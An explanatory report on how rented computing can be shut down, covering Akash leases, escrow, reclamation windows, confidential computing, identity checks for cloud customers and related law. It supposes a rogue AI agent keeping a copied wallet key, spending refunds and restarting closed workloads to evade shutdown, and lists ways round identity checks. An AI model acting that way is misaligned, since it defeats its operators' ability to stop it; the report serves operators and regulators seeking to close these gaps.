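The tenant puts a minimum of about 5 ACT into escrow when it creates the deployment. The chain's program, not a company, holds this money, pays it to the host block by block, and returns what is left when the tenant closes the deployment.

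Bids usually arrive within two minutes, and the tenant's workload normally starts within a minute of the host receiving the manifest. Because hosts' software bids automatically, the workload may well be running before anyone at the host has looked at the tenant.

Anyone can look up a lease on the chain. Someone who knows an agent's wallet address can list its deployments, the hosts running them and the money left in escrow, which is far more than Vast.ai would tell a stranger about a customer. But an address doesn't reveal who owns it, and an agent may have several.

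### How a lease ends

The tenant, the host or an empty escrow account can end a lease, with different consequences for the rest of the deployment:

| What happens | The group | The unspent money |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant closes the lease | Stays open, and a new order appears automatically | Stays in escrow |
| The tenant closes the whole deployment | Closes for good | Returns to the tenant |
| The host closes its bid | Pauses until the tenant restarts or closes it | Stays in escrow |
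| The escrow runs out | The workload stops, and the tenant needs a new deployment | None is left |

Akash's documentation is inconsistent about what happens to a tenant's money after a host closes its bid. *Deployments & Lifecycle* says the money returns to the tenant, but the *Provider FAQ and Guide* says that only the tenant can close the deployment and that the escrow account stays open until then. The guide's explanation is more detailed and fits the marketplace's other rules, so tenants should expect to have to close the deployment to get their money back.

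Destroying an agent's keys is a sensible early step when shutting it down on an ordinary cloud service, but on Akash the operator needs the tenant's private wallet key to close the deployment. Suppose the operator deletes the only copy while $1,000 is left in escrow. The workload can run for almost another week, and the operator can no longer sign the transaction to end it. If the host then closes its bid, the workload stops but the remaining money is stuck.

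The operator should therefore close every deployment under the agent's address before giving up the key. The refund goes to the wallet, where an agent that has kept a copy of the key could spend it on another machine. Akash has no password reset that would disable the copied key. The operator can convert the ACT back into AKT and send it to a different wallet, but may have to do so before the agent spends the refund.

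Waiting for the escrow to run out is less reliable, because the tenant can add money at any time. Akash also introduced a multi-depositor escrow account, so emptying the agent's own wallet may not be enough if somebody else is willing to pay. The network's circuit breaker doesn't stop existing workloads either. When it pauses the creation of new ACT, tenants can top up their escrow with AKT instead.

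There can also be a short delay between the money running out and the chain noticing. The program doesn't move money at every block. According to Akash Network's description of escrow accounts, it updates the balance when something triggers a settlement, such as the host withdrawing its earnings. The calculation is simple:

1. Count the blocks since the last settlement.
2. Work out how many of them the balance can pay for in full.
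3. Transfer the money for those blocks to the host.
4. If the balance couldn't cover every block, pay out whatever is left and mark the account as overdrawn.

Suppose computing costs one cent per block and an account had $1 at its last settlement, 130 blocks ago. The host gets $1 for the first 100 blocks and nothing for the last 30, which are about three minutes of computing. Hosts can keep this loss small by withdrawing often.

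### The reclamation window

Until 2026, a host could close a lease at any moment, and the tenant might lose its data. On June 11, 2026, Akash completed a change that lets the host and tenant agree on a notice period in advance. The rules are in Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation*.

A tenant that wants notice states a minimum notice window in its order, and the chain rejects bids that offer less. A host can also offer a window to tenants that haven't asked for one. By default, the window must be between 1 hour and 720 hours (30 days). The winning bid sets its length, so a tenant that asks for 24 hours gets 72 if the host offers 72.

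A lease with a window can be in one of four states:

- **Active.** The workload runs and the host earns its normal rate. The chain rejects any attempt by the host to close the lease. The host has to send a separate notice first, which moves the lease to the reclaiming state and sets a deadline.
- **Reclaiming.** The workload keeps running at the full price. The chain still rejects closure by the host until the deadline passes, but the tenant can close the lease whenever it likes.
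- **Closed.** The tenant has closed the lease, or the host has closed it after the deadline.
- **Insufficient funds.** The escrow account has closed, usually because the money ran out. A lease can go straight here from either of the first two states, whatever notice the host had promised.

Suppose a host with a 72-hour window sends notice at noon on Monday. It can close the lease from noon on Thursday, by which time the tenant will have paid it another $432. The host has to send another transaction to close the lease. If it forgets, the workload can carry on until the tenant closes the lease or the money runs out.

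The window protects a tenant only while the tenant can pay. A tenant with a 30-day window and enough money in escrow for one day has one day of protection. Adding money during the window keeps the workload running but doesn't move the deadline.

The notice rule is good for ordinary maintenance. It is more awkward when a host discovers a tenant attacking other people's computers, because the specification has no exception for abuse, emergencies or legal orders. If the host has promised 30 days' notice, it can't close the lease on the chain for 30 days, even if the tenant is running a botnet.

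Hosts can limit the problem when they set up their machines. According to Akash Network's *Reclamation*, a guide for hosts, they offer no notice window by default, and a host that offers one must use the same length for all its bids. The guide suggests that windows of 24 to 72 hours will attract more tenants, but every tenant then gets that much notice, including those that didn't ask for it. A host that expects to remove abusive tenants quickly would do better with a one-hour window or none.

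Version 0.1.1 of akt, the command-line tool Akash now recommends to hosts, can close a bid but can't send the notice that has to come first. A host that has promised a window can't start the countdown unless it has another way to send the notice. The guide advises hosts without one not to offer windows until akt can send the notice.

### Reason codes

Hosts give a reason when they close a bid, and another when they start a reclamation. Akash Network's *Lease Management* lists four codes:

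| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 10000 | The workload or its environment is unstable |
| 10001 | The host is retiring the capacity |
| 10002 | Unspecified |
| 10003 | The tenant didn't send a manifest in time |

None of the codes covers abuse or a legal order, so a host that removes a tenant for sending spam will probably choose "unspecified". Anyone searching the chain for earlier complaints about the tenant would learn very little from that. The numbering allows for thousands more codes, and adding one for abuse would be an easy improvement, though hosts could also use it unfairly against customers they wanted to replace.

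The host's two reasons can differ, and the blockchain records both. In June 2026, Akash finished work on showing tenants why a lease had closed. Tenants often blamed the host when their own money had run out or their software had crashed, according to Akash Network's *Lease Termination Reasons* (2024).

### What the chain can't enforce

The blockchain can reject a transaction, but it can't keep a machine switched on. A host that has promised 72 hours' notice can still unplug the server after five minutes, or delete the workload and leave everything else running. The lease's status will remain "active" or "reclaiming" because nobody has validly closed it.

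The chain also imposes little penalty on a host that switches off early. Hosts lock up AKT only while they have active bids and leases, according to Akash Network's *Providers & Leases*, and the reclamation rules include no fine for an early shutdown. The host risks its reputation, and perhaps a legal claim if the tenant can identify it.

The host may even keep earning money while the machine is off, because the settlement calculation multiplies the price by the number of blocks whether or not the machine is working. Suppose a host turns the machine off at 6 p.m. on Friday and the tenant notices at 9 a.m. on Monday. The lease has been open for 63 hours in that time, so the host can collect $378. On Vast.ai, the customer would have paid nothing for those hours.

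The tenant can limit the loss by closing the lease, which stops further payments. *Providers & Leases* recommends waiting 15 to 30 minutes in case the problem is temporary, then moving to another host. But the tenant has to notice the problem first. Akash doesn't automatically alert tenants when their escrow is low, and a proposal to notify them of hosts' outages (Murty, 2024, *Provider Notifications*) is still a draft.

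A host with good reason to stop a workload during a reclamation window can do so before closing the lease. It can send the notice immediately to start the countdown, remove the workload from the machine, and, if it can reach the tenant, explain that closing the lease will end the charges. After the deadline, the host can close the lease and return what it earned while the machine was idle. It also needs to check that the workload stays off, because its own software may try to restore anything that belongs to an active lease.

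The opposite mismatch, in which software keeps running after its lease has closed, matters more to somebody who wants a workload stopped. The *Provider FAQ and Guide* warns of these "dangling deployments", which occur when a message fails to reach the host's cluster. The host then provides free computing to the tenant. Akash says this should be rare, and asks hosts to check for it periodically by comparing the chain's list of active leases with the programs running on their machines.

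An operator who sees "closed" on the chain therefore knows that payments have ended, but should ask the host to confirm that the workload is gone too. If the operator can't reach the host, they can try connecting to the workload, but this gives weaker evidence because a program that doesn't answer may still be running without its public address.

### Why stopping one host may not stop the tenant

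When a host closes its bid, the tenant's group is only paused. The tenant can restart it, which opens a new order for other hosts to bid on. The group also keeps the tenant's reclamation requirement, so the next host may have to promise notice too.

When the tenant closes a lease itself, the new order opens without a restart. An operator who closes an agent's lease could be surprised to see hosts bidding for the same job. The job can't run again until somebody with the tenant's key accepts a bid and the new host receives the manifest, but an agent that still has the key could accept a bid and send the manifest within minutes. Closing the whole deployment avoids the problem, because its groups can't reopen.

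Some tenants use several hosts at once. Akash encourages businesses to do this for important services, so that one failure doesn't take down a website. Each group in a deployment can also have its own host and lease. A complaint to one host may therefore remove only part of a harmful service.

The blockchain makes it easier to find a tenant's workloads on other hosts. The host's records label each workload with the tenant's wallet address and deployment number. A host that receives a complaint can look up the address, and an investigator can then search the chain for the tenant's leases with other hosts and contact them. If the tenant uses a different wallet for each deployment, the investigator will need other evidence to connect the deployments.

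Hosts on Akash are also somewhat easier to contact than those on Vast.ai, because they publish details such as their region, and a workload's default web address includes the host's domain name. But hosts register themselves, so a tenant that wants more assurance has to limit its order to hosts an auditor has vouched for.

### What a host knows about the workload

Before a lease begins, the host sees the tenant's address and the hardware the tenant wants. It doesn't learn which software it has agreed to run until the manifest arrives, so it can't refuse a program while bidding. To refuse one, it has to accept the job and then close the bid.

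The *Provider FAQ and Guide* describes a script that checks the names of software images (packages that contain a program and everything it needs to run) every five minutes and automatically closes leases that use unwanted ones. The guide calls this "suboptimal". A later warning in *Lease Management* tells hosts not to automate closures with the old tool, and to use exact rules, a log of every transaction and a separate key with limited permissions. Even then, the chain will reject an automatic closure if the host has promised a reclamation window.

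An image's name is weak evidence of how a tenant is using it, because the same web server can display a bakery's menu or a fake bank login page. The tenant can also change the image, its settings or the command it runs without a new lease. The host receives the updated manifest but would miss the change if it checked the software only on the first day.

On an ordinary lease, the host's operating system has full access to the workload's memory, so a determined host could inspect the data and the running program. This access helps with an investigation, but it is a serious drawback for a hospital or a company with a valuable AI model, which may not know who owns the machine.

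### Confidential computing

Akash launched confidential computing in July 2026 to address that drawback, and still describes it as experimental. The workload runs in a small virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts. According to Akash Network's *Confidential Compute*, neither the host's operating system nor its administrators can read that memory. The tenant requests this protection with one line in its order, and only hosts with suitable hardware can bid.

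With the GPU version, the hardware also encrypts data between the processor and the GPU, and switches off the GPU's performance counters, which could otherwise reveal something about what the program is doing. The GPU's memory isn't encrypted, because the design treats memory inside the chip's package as physically secure. Only some expensive chips support this mode. Akash Network's *Confidential Compute Hardware* lists Nvidia's H100, H200, B100, B200 and GB200, so the gaming cards in people's homes don't support it.

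The host can still see some of what a tenant runs. According to Akash Network's specification for the feature, *Confidential Compute via Kata Containers*, the host's software writes the instruction that names the tenant's image. Akash currently accepts only public images for these workloads, so a suspicious host can download and examine the same image. This shows the host what the program was at the start, but the program may then fetch something else. In Akash's demonstration, a standard public image starts up and downloads a language model. The manifest contains the command that names the model, but not users' questions or the model's answers.

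Confidential computing mostly prevents a host handling an abuse complaint from inspecting the tenant's workload. The host still has the time of the complaint, the tenant's address, the name of the image and whatever it can see of the network traffic. It may have to decide on that evidence alone, and will sometimes cut off an innocent tenant or leave a harmful one running.

The host can always turn off an encrypted virtual machine. For this reason, Cube AI's *AMD SEV-SNP vs Intel TDX*, which compares the two processor technologies that Akash supports, lists denial of service as outside their protection. Turning off the machine loses the memory's contents, so an investigator who might want evidence from a confidential workload would need the tenant's cooperation before the host stops it.

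Tenants can check that they have this protection through attestation. The tenant sends a random 64-byte number to the machine, and the processor returns a signed report that includes the number, which proves that the report is fresh. The tenant then compares the report with the values it expects. Requesting confidential computing without this check proves little, as Akash's founder, Osuri, admits in the launch post, *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash*. Attestation lets the tenant verify that the machine is genuine, but it doesn't let the host check whether the workload is harmless.

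Osuri also writes that memory encryption keeps data from anyone with physical access to the machine, which is probably too strong a claim for a marketplace where strangers own the machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* distinguishes a protected machine in a cloud company's guarded building from one in "somebody's side-channel lab", where the owner can attach equipment and try to extract secrets. A tenant can't tell from an ordinary attestation report which of the two they have rented.

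Super Protocol, another network of independent hosts, is built entirely around confidential computing. NVIDIA describes it as a system with no central data centre, where hosts offer machines with confidential H100 chips. The main difference in control from Akash is that owners of AI models and datasets can restrict their products to particular protected devices or locations. On Akash, the tenant chooses the software and the host, and a model's owner has no part in the lease. Such a restriction can prevent a model from starting in the wrong place, but stopping one that is already running still depends on whoever controls the machine or the job.

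### What token holders can change

AKT holders can vote on changes to the chain's program, and these changes can affect existing leases. A 2026 upgrade proposal published by Polkachu converted prices to ACT in active leases, open orders and bids, and escrow accounts. No tenant or host had to sign a new agreement. The same method could in principle close a particular lease or block a particular address.

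A vote would be a poor emergency tool. The most recent major one, on moving the AKT token to another blockchain, took a week, from October 26 to November 2, 2026. Akash has a faster procedure for urgent changes, but somebody still has to write the new code, persuade the voters and get the code installed on the computers that run the chain. Many voters would also object on principle, because Akash treats open access without permission as a core property of the network. Even if the vote passed, the host would still have to turn off the workload.

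Votes are better suited to changing the rules for everyone. Token holders could lower the 30-day maximum for reclamation windows or approve an exception for security emergencies. An exception would need some way to decide what counts as an emergency, because if hosts decided for themselves, honest tenants could hardly rely on the promised notice.

The roughly 100 validators, the computers that produce the chain's blocks, have more limited power. A validator can leave a tenant's transaction out of its own block, but the next validator may include it, so validators would have to coordinate to block an address. Blocking it would stop the tenant from making new leases, adding money or closing existing leases.

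### What the company behind the website can block

Most people don't write blockchain transactions by hand. They use a website called Akash Console, and how much control the company behind it has depends on which version they use. Akash Network's *Console Split* (2026) divided the site in two:

- On the managed version, customers sign up with an email address and pay by card. The service holds the wallet and signs transactions for them.
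- On Console Air, customers connect their own wallet and sign every transaction themselves. The proposal promises "no gatekeeping layer between the user and the chain".

The company controls a managed customer's wallet, so, like Vast.ai, it should be able to close a deployment or stop paying for it. It already limits free trial deployments to 24 hours, according to Akash Network's *Using Console with Your Wallet*, while deployments from a customer's own wallet have no such limit. Card customers account for over 85% of spending on Console, so a complaint to the company is worth trying, though that figure excludes people who use Akash without Console.

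When an agent uses a managed account, revoking the agent's API key prevents it from creating new deployments, but existing ones continue because Console automatically pays for them from the account's balance, according to Akash Network's *Getting Started* guide. The operator has to log in and close them.

Blocking the website has very little effect on a customer with their own wallet. The lease is on the chain and the workload is on the host's machine, so both can continue without it. The customer can also switch to Akash's command-line tool or run Console Air on their own computer.

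Much the same applies to the companies that make wallet apps, such as Keplr. The app stores the customer's key and uses it to sign transactions. If Keplr refused to serve a customer, the customer could load the key into a different app. Blocking the money itself depends on whether the token has an issuer that can freeze it.

Overclock Labs has more direct power over some hosts. Through the Homenode programme, people with an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090 graphics card at home can rent it out by joining a regional cluster. Akash Homenode's *Terms of Service*, last updated in February 2026, allow the company to close a participant's account, remove the device and stop payments at its sole discretion and without notice. That would take the machine out of the marketplace, but a tenant using it could look for another host.

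### Changes in 2027

Some of these arrangements may not last. In 2025, Akash's founder announced that the project would leave its own blockchain and called Solana, a much larger one, a "strong contender" to replace it, The Block reported. *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* (Daodu, 2026) reports that token holders approved moving AKT to Solana in November 2026, with 97.3% in favour.

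That vote covers only the token. Moving the marketplace needs another vote, and the plan calls for at least six weeks of testing with 25 or more hosts, followed by a 14-day rehearsal. Until the marketplace moves, leases and escrow stay on the current chain. If it does move, who can change the marketplace's program will matter most to anyone who may need to stop a lease. On Solana, a program's creator can keep a key that allows its holder to replace the code. A small group with that key could act much faster than thousands of voters, but could also abuse it.

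Akash plans to offer forward contracts that let customers buy GPU time months ahead, according to Bacudo (2026) in *Akash launches forward market for future GPU capacity*. Each contract will cover one or more calendar months and deliver GPU time instead of cash. A pilot for certified participants should begin in the first quarter of 2027, with wider access in the second. There is no workload to stop before delivery begins, so an operator shutting down an agent would need to look for contracts the agent has signed as well as machines it is using.

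## Identity checks at the time of purchase

A host on Akash can shut down a workload, and a hosting company can shut down a rented server, without knowing who the customer is. An identity (KYC) check instead helps a company find all the machines that belong to one customer and recognise a customer who comes back under another name.

Suppose a hosting company learns that one of its servers is attacking other computers. The same customer has three more servers under two other accounts, with different email addresses and payment cards. Without an identity check, the hosting company can switch off the first server but may never link it to the others. If it had verified the same business registration number for all three accounts, it could find all four servers with one search. It could also refuse the customer if they tried to sign up again, which Runpod and other marketplaces find hard to do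 when they ban someone.

An identity record can also make a government order less disruptive. If Anthropic had recorded its users' nationalities, it could have obeyed the June 2026 order without withdrawing two models from everyone.

The record can also help the customer. An operator who has deleted an agent's keys may need to convince the hosting company that the account is theirs, and a verified company record is much better proof than a plausible email.

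An identity check is only accurate on the day it is done. The customer may later sell the account, share it with a friend, or transfer credit to a stranger, as Vast.ai allows. A company that relies on identity records therefore needs to check again when something important changes, such as the payment card or the owner of the business.

### Proposals for large AI customers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify their largest AI customers. They suggested starting with customers who use about as much computation as training GPT-4 did, which cost an estimated $50 million. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate a customer's total computation without looking at its code or data.

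A customer above the threshold would provide its registration details and the names of its directors and beneficial owners (the people who own at least 25% of the company or substantially control it). For each beneficial owner, the cloud company would collect a date of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number. It would check these details against official registries, ask in general terms what the computing was for, and find out whether the customer was subletting any of it.

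For customers who approach the threshold gradually, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of it, which would be roughly $25 million and $40 million of a $50 million training run. If a customer reached the threshold without completing the check, the cloud company would end the customer's access.

Cloud companies would also report high-risk customers to the government. These might include customers who are on a sanctions list, have unclear funding, or ask for far more computing than today's leading models need. The government could then order a cloud company to pause or stop the service, which the identity check alone wouldn't allow.

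Heim and colleagues developed this idea further in 2024. They compare cloud companies to airlines, which verify passengers' identities and can refuse to let them board. Cloud companies would keep records linking each account to a real person or firm, so investigators could identify who was responsible for an incident. In many cases the records would stay with the company until the government had legal authority to see them. Heim and colleagues also suggest milder responses than closing an account, such as turning off only the suspicious workload or reducing the customer's computing power during an investigation. These would be useful when a large customer runs its ordinary business on the same account.

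*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar checks worldwide, as part of a system that could pause dangerous AI training. Large cloud companies would log computing use under verified identities and provide no more than a set amount to unverified customers. Regulators would audit the logs and check customers against international sanctions lists. Companies that didn't comply could face fines, bans or prosecution.

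Al Ramiah and colleagues cite as a precedent the US Treasury's $1.3 billion fine against TD Bank in 2024 over its identity checks. The fine shows that regulators can punish failures severely, but also that a large bank's checks can fail badly even though banks have had to run them for decades.

### Small rentals and marketplaces without an operator

These proposals would miss most of the customers on a GPU marketplace. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so eight of them could perform at most about 2 × 10²² in a month. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a thousand times more. Renting the eight chips for a month would cost $11,520 at $2 per chip per hour. They could run a capable AI agent around the clock, but a customer would need to rent them for about 80 years to reach Egan and Heim's threshold.

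Heim and colleagues would waive some requirements for small customers, which makes sense if the goal is to oversee the most powerful models without burdening everyone else. But a rogue agent could be a small customer, and the waiver would then make its servers harder to find. Egan and Heim's proposal would partly solve this by requiring a light check on all cloud customers and a detailed one on the largest.

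A large customer can also look small by dividing its work among several cloud companies. Egan and Heim suggest that these companies share information to detect this, perhaps with cryptographic methods that let two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. US competition law may limit such sharing, so Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance. A company-run marketplace such as Vast.ai has less of this problem within its own business, because it can add up everything an account rents from different hosts.

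Akash has no central company to check buyers' identities. If a law required "the provider" to do so, the duty would presumably fall on each host. A host's software bids for work automatically and receives only the tenant's wallet address, and a tenant can create another address in seconds. Some hosts are also poorly equipped to store tenants' passport details securely.

An independent checker could verify tenants and vouch for their wallets, much as auditors already vouch for hosts. A host could then set its software to bid only on orders from approved wallets. But other hosts could keep serving everyone else, so a voluntary system would mostly protect hosts that wanted to be careful. Customers of the managed version of Akash Console would be easier to check, because a company holds their wallets and takes their card payments.

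Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose registering high-performance chips and tracking each change of ownership. On Akash, a registry could help an investigator find a machine's owner when the host doesn't answer messages. It would identify the host, who can stop the workload, but it would not identify the tenant.

### US law in late 2026

The United States still appears to have no general rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. It came closest in January 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, proposed one in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal would have required US companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of foreign customers. It also covered their foreign resellers, according to *Proposed requirements to mitigate risks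 posed by malicious use*, a summary from the time.

Unlike the research proposals, the Commerce proposal had no minimum purchase and covered free trials. Providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and the IP addresses used to reach the account. They would also have had to establish which customers were foreign, so Americans would have faced some checks too. Commerce probably had larger companies in mind, but it defined providers so broadly that an American hobbyist renting out a graphics card through Akash might have qualified.

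The comment period ended in April 2024, and there is no sign of a final rule. The proposal relied partly on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Its other basis, a January 2021 order on malicious cyber activity, would still allow Commerce to revive the proposal.

A narrower rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Before then, US export controls restricted shipments of advanced chips to China but generally didn't stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in another country. BIS had concluded in 2009 that its export rules didn't cover providing computing power over the internet, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that Megaspeed International, a data centre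 company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to such chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centres and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence on their customers", including their direct and indirect owners. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a company can't protect itself by deliberately not asking.

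Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so reaching the threshold would take roughly 760 of them, in one data centre or a linked group. A customer with eight H100s would have about 1% of that.

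A single check at the time of purchase isn't enough under this rule, because a data centre also needs a licence if it starts providing that much computing to Chinese companies after the chips arrive. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. A Chinese company that has prepaid until June could lose access to its machines in February.

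A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would go further by extending export controls to remote access itself, according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act*. In August it was still with the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. The summary doesn't mention identity checks, but a cloud company could hardly obey restrictions on foreign users without knowing which users were foreign.

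A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This could encourage companies to share information, but they couldn't report much if they knew little about their customers.

### China, the EU and the UK

China already imposes the kind of general duty that Commerce proposed. Its law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, requires companies that sell cloud services or server hosting to obtain customers' real identities and bars them from serving customers who refuse. The law sets no minimum purchase, so it covers the small rentals that the American and global research proposals leave out.

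Neither the EU nor the UK appears to have an equivalent for cloud customers. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risks, but the resulting duties fall on the developer. The EU's Digital Services Act requires some online marketplaces to verify businesses that sell to consumers. That might cover a professional GPU host, but not the person renting the GPU.

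### Thresholds for prepaid cards

Governments have regulated identity checks on prepaid cards for longer, because criminals can use the cards to launder money. In the United States, the main rule is a 2011 regulation from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. It applies to card programmes run by companies other than banks, because banks have their own identification rules. In the EU, the current limits come from a 2018 directive, and countries may set stricter ones.

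| Where | Type of card | When an identity check becomes necessary |
|---|---|---|
| US | Closed-loop | If the card can hold more than $2,000 on any day |
| US | Open-loop | If the card can hold more than $1,000, or a holder can load or spend more than that in a day |
| US | Either type | If a shop sells one person more than $10,000 of prepaid value in a day |
| EU, until July 2027 | Open-loop | If the card can hold more than €150, or the holder spends more than €50 in one online payment |

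In the US, an open-loop card below the $1,000 limit still requires a check if the holder can send money abroad, transfer it to another cardholder or reload the card with cash. A shop need not check buyers under the $10,000 rule if it adopts reasonable procedures to prevent sales above that amount. For a check, the company collects the buyer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. The company running the programme must keep access to this information for five years after the last use of the card.

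The EU exemption also has conditions. For example, a reloadable card qualifies only if the holder can spend at most €150 a month with it, and only in one country. Many closed-loop gift cards fall outside these rules because they don't count as electronic money.

On July 10, 2027, a new EU regulation will replace the directive's limits with a single set of rules. The €150 maximum will remain, but a supervisor will have to approve the exemption, and no reloadable card will qualify. The card must work only with the issuer or within a network of service providers, and the holder must not be able to exchange the balance for cash or cryptocurrency. A Visa gift card that works almost everywhere probably won't qualify. Banks that process card payments for EU merchants will also have to refuse anonymous prepaid cards from outside the EU, unless EU standards make an exception for low-risk cards.

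### What record a €49 or €51 payment leaves

Suppose somebody in the EU buys a non-reloadable €150 card with cash in December 2026 and uses it to rent a server online. The country applies the directive's limits without tightening them. If the server costs €49, the issuer can approve the payment without knowing who holds the card. If it costs €51, the issuer must identify the holder first, and will probably decline the payment until it has done so. Once the payment goes through, these records exist:

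| Who has the record | After a €49 payment | After a €51 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | The time and place of the sale | The same |
| Card issuer | The card number and its payments | The same, plus the holder's verified identity |
| Hosting company | The account, email address, internet addresses and server | The same |

In both cases, the hosting company can turn off the server, and the issuer can freeze the card's remaining balance because it has the card number. The extra €2 matters when an investigator wants to know what else the customer has bought. With a verified name, the issuer can look for other cards registered to the same person, and each payment from those cards leads to another seller.

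The €49 payment is below the threshold and leaves a weaker trail, but the investigator can still ask the issuer where else the card was used. The shop's security cameras, the email address and the IP addresses may also help.

The card issuer doesn't pass the holder's identity on to the hosting company, so the company has the same information whether or not the issuer checked who the holder was. If a customer returns with a new email address and a new card, the company won't recognise them. Strict rules for cards therefore can't replace identity checks by whoever sells the computing power.

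### Privacy

Companies that collect identity documents may expose them in a data breach or use them for other purposes. Egan and Heim answer that their scheme wouldn't require cloud companies to look at customers' code or data, and that large customers already give similar information to their banks. Heim and colleagues add that privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR mainly protect individuals, while they have corporate customers in mind.

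These replies are convincing when the buyer is a developer spending $50 million on a model, but much weaker when the buyer is a student renting a GPU for an evening. Marketplaces have many customers like the student.

An independent checker could reduce the problem. It would verify the student's passport once and give each marketplace a different code for the student. The code would stay the same at that marketplace and would not reveal the student's name. The marketplace could then ban every account linked to the code, and a court could order the checker to provide the name. Because the codes would differ, the marketplaces couldn't combine their records to track the student. The drawback is that an investigator who found a harmful server at one marketplace would need the checker's help to find the same customer's servers at another.

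This would protect privacy less than the untraceable credits cryptographers have designed, but it would let a company cut off one person without voiding anyone else's credit.

### Cost to small providers

Identity checks have been expensive in finance. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. They expect their scheme to be much cheaper because it would affect few customers, mostly at companies as large as Microsoft and Amazon.

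A small marketplace would find it harder to afford checking every customer. If each check cost $2, it would add 40% to the price of a $5 rental but only about 0.02% to the $11,520 rental of eight H100s. Some honest customers would also leave rather than upload a passport to try out a GPU.

A marketplace could instead require the check once a customer had spent a certain amount. Runpod already limits how fast new accounts can spend, and it could ask for identification before raising the limit. If the check came after the first $100, somebody with many email addresses could still get $100 of anonymous computing from each new account. The marketplace would have to set the amount low enough to make this tedious, and use payment details and IP addresses to spot customers who open several accounts.

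### Sales moving elsewhere

If only some sellers check identities, customers can avoid the checks by buying from the others. Egan and Heim warn that the United States could lose business this way if it acted alone, and that its influence over cloud computing would shrink as customers left. They recommend persuading allies to adopt similar rules, with the threat of withholding US chips as a last resort.

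The November 2026 rule already partly uses that leverage, because it applies to any data centre that uses the covered chips, whatever country it is in. It puts less pressure on a host who already owns a few chips and doesn't need more, so a determined customer will probably find a host who doesn't check identity.

Large customers have fewer alternatives because developers prefer thousands of closely connected chips in one place. Egan and Heim note that buyers usually have to request such clusters in advance and negotiate with a sales team. An identity check adds little delay to such a sale. It would do less to stop someone who needs only one GPU, because single GPUs are easy to find.

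### False and borrowed identities

A customer can hide their identity by buying through a shell company, which exists mainly on paper. In 2023, Egan and Heim hoped that a new US rule would make this harder by requiring companies to report their real owners to FinCEN. But in March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from the rule. A cloud company can still ask an American customer who owns it, but often can't check the answer against FinCEN's records.

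A real person may also lend or sell their identity. The documents will be genuine, so the purchase can pass even a careful check while someone else controls the machines. Investigators can still question the person named in the record and link any accounts that use the same name, but a customer who can keep finding new names can keep returning.

Resellers create a similar difficulty even when no one lies, because a cloud company may correctly identify a business that then rents the machines to others. Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies ask about these subtenants. Cancellation would also be easier if the contract required the reseller to keep its own identity records and to cut off a subtenant on request. The cloud company could then stop one subtenant without shutting down all the reseller's customers.

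Even good rules need enforcement. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators didn't enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, banks began filing far more reports. Their customers tried harder to avoid being reported, often by splitting large cash transactions into amounts below the $10,000 reporting threshold, which Congress later made a crime.

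## Government and court orders after purchase

A verified identity lets a government name the customer in an order. Whether the order stops a machine depends on who receives it and in which country. Prepayment makes little difference, because the government objects to the customer or to what the machine is doing.

| Route | Who must obey | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Order to a provider or issuer | The company named in it | Companies with no presence or property in that country |
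| Sanctions | Everyone that country's laws bind | Foreigners, though many obey anyway |
| Seizure of servers | Whoever runs the building | The border, unless foreign police help |
| Order to a domain registry or network carrier | That registry or carrier | The machine, which keeps running |

### Orders to the seller

Service sellers rarely have a contractual reason to resist a government or court order. AWS's terms, for example, let it end an agreement at a government's request.

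A US federal injunction binds only the parties, their employees and agents, and others who knowingly work with them to break it. If a company wins an injunction against someone who is attacking it from a rented server, the hosting company may not have to do anything, so the victim should ask the court for an order that covers the hosting company too.

A US court can order AWS to turn off a machine in Ireland, because AWS is an American company and the court's power over it extends to machines abroad. The court has no way to force a host in St Petersburg to do the same if that host has no American office, bank account or suppliers.

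### What sanctions do to prepaid service

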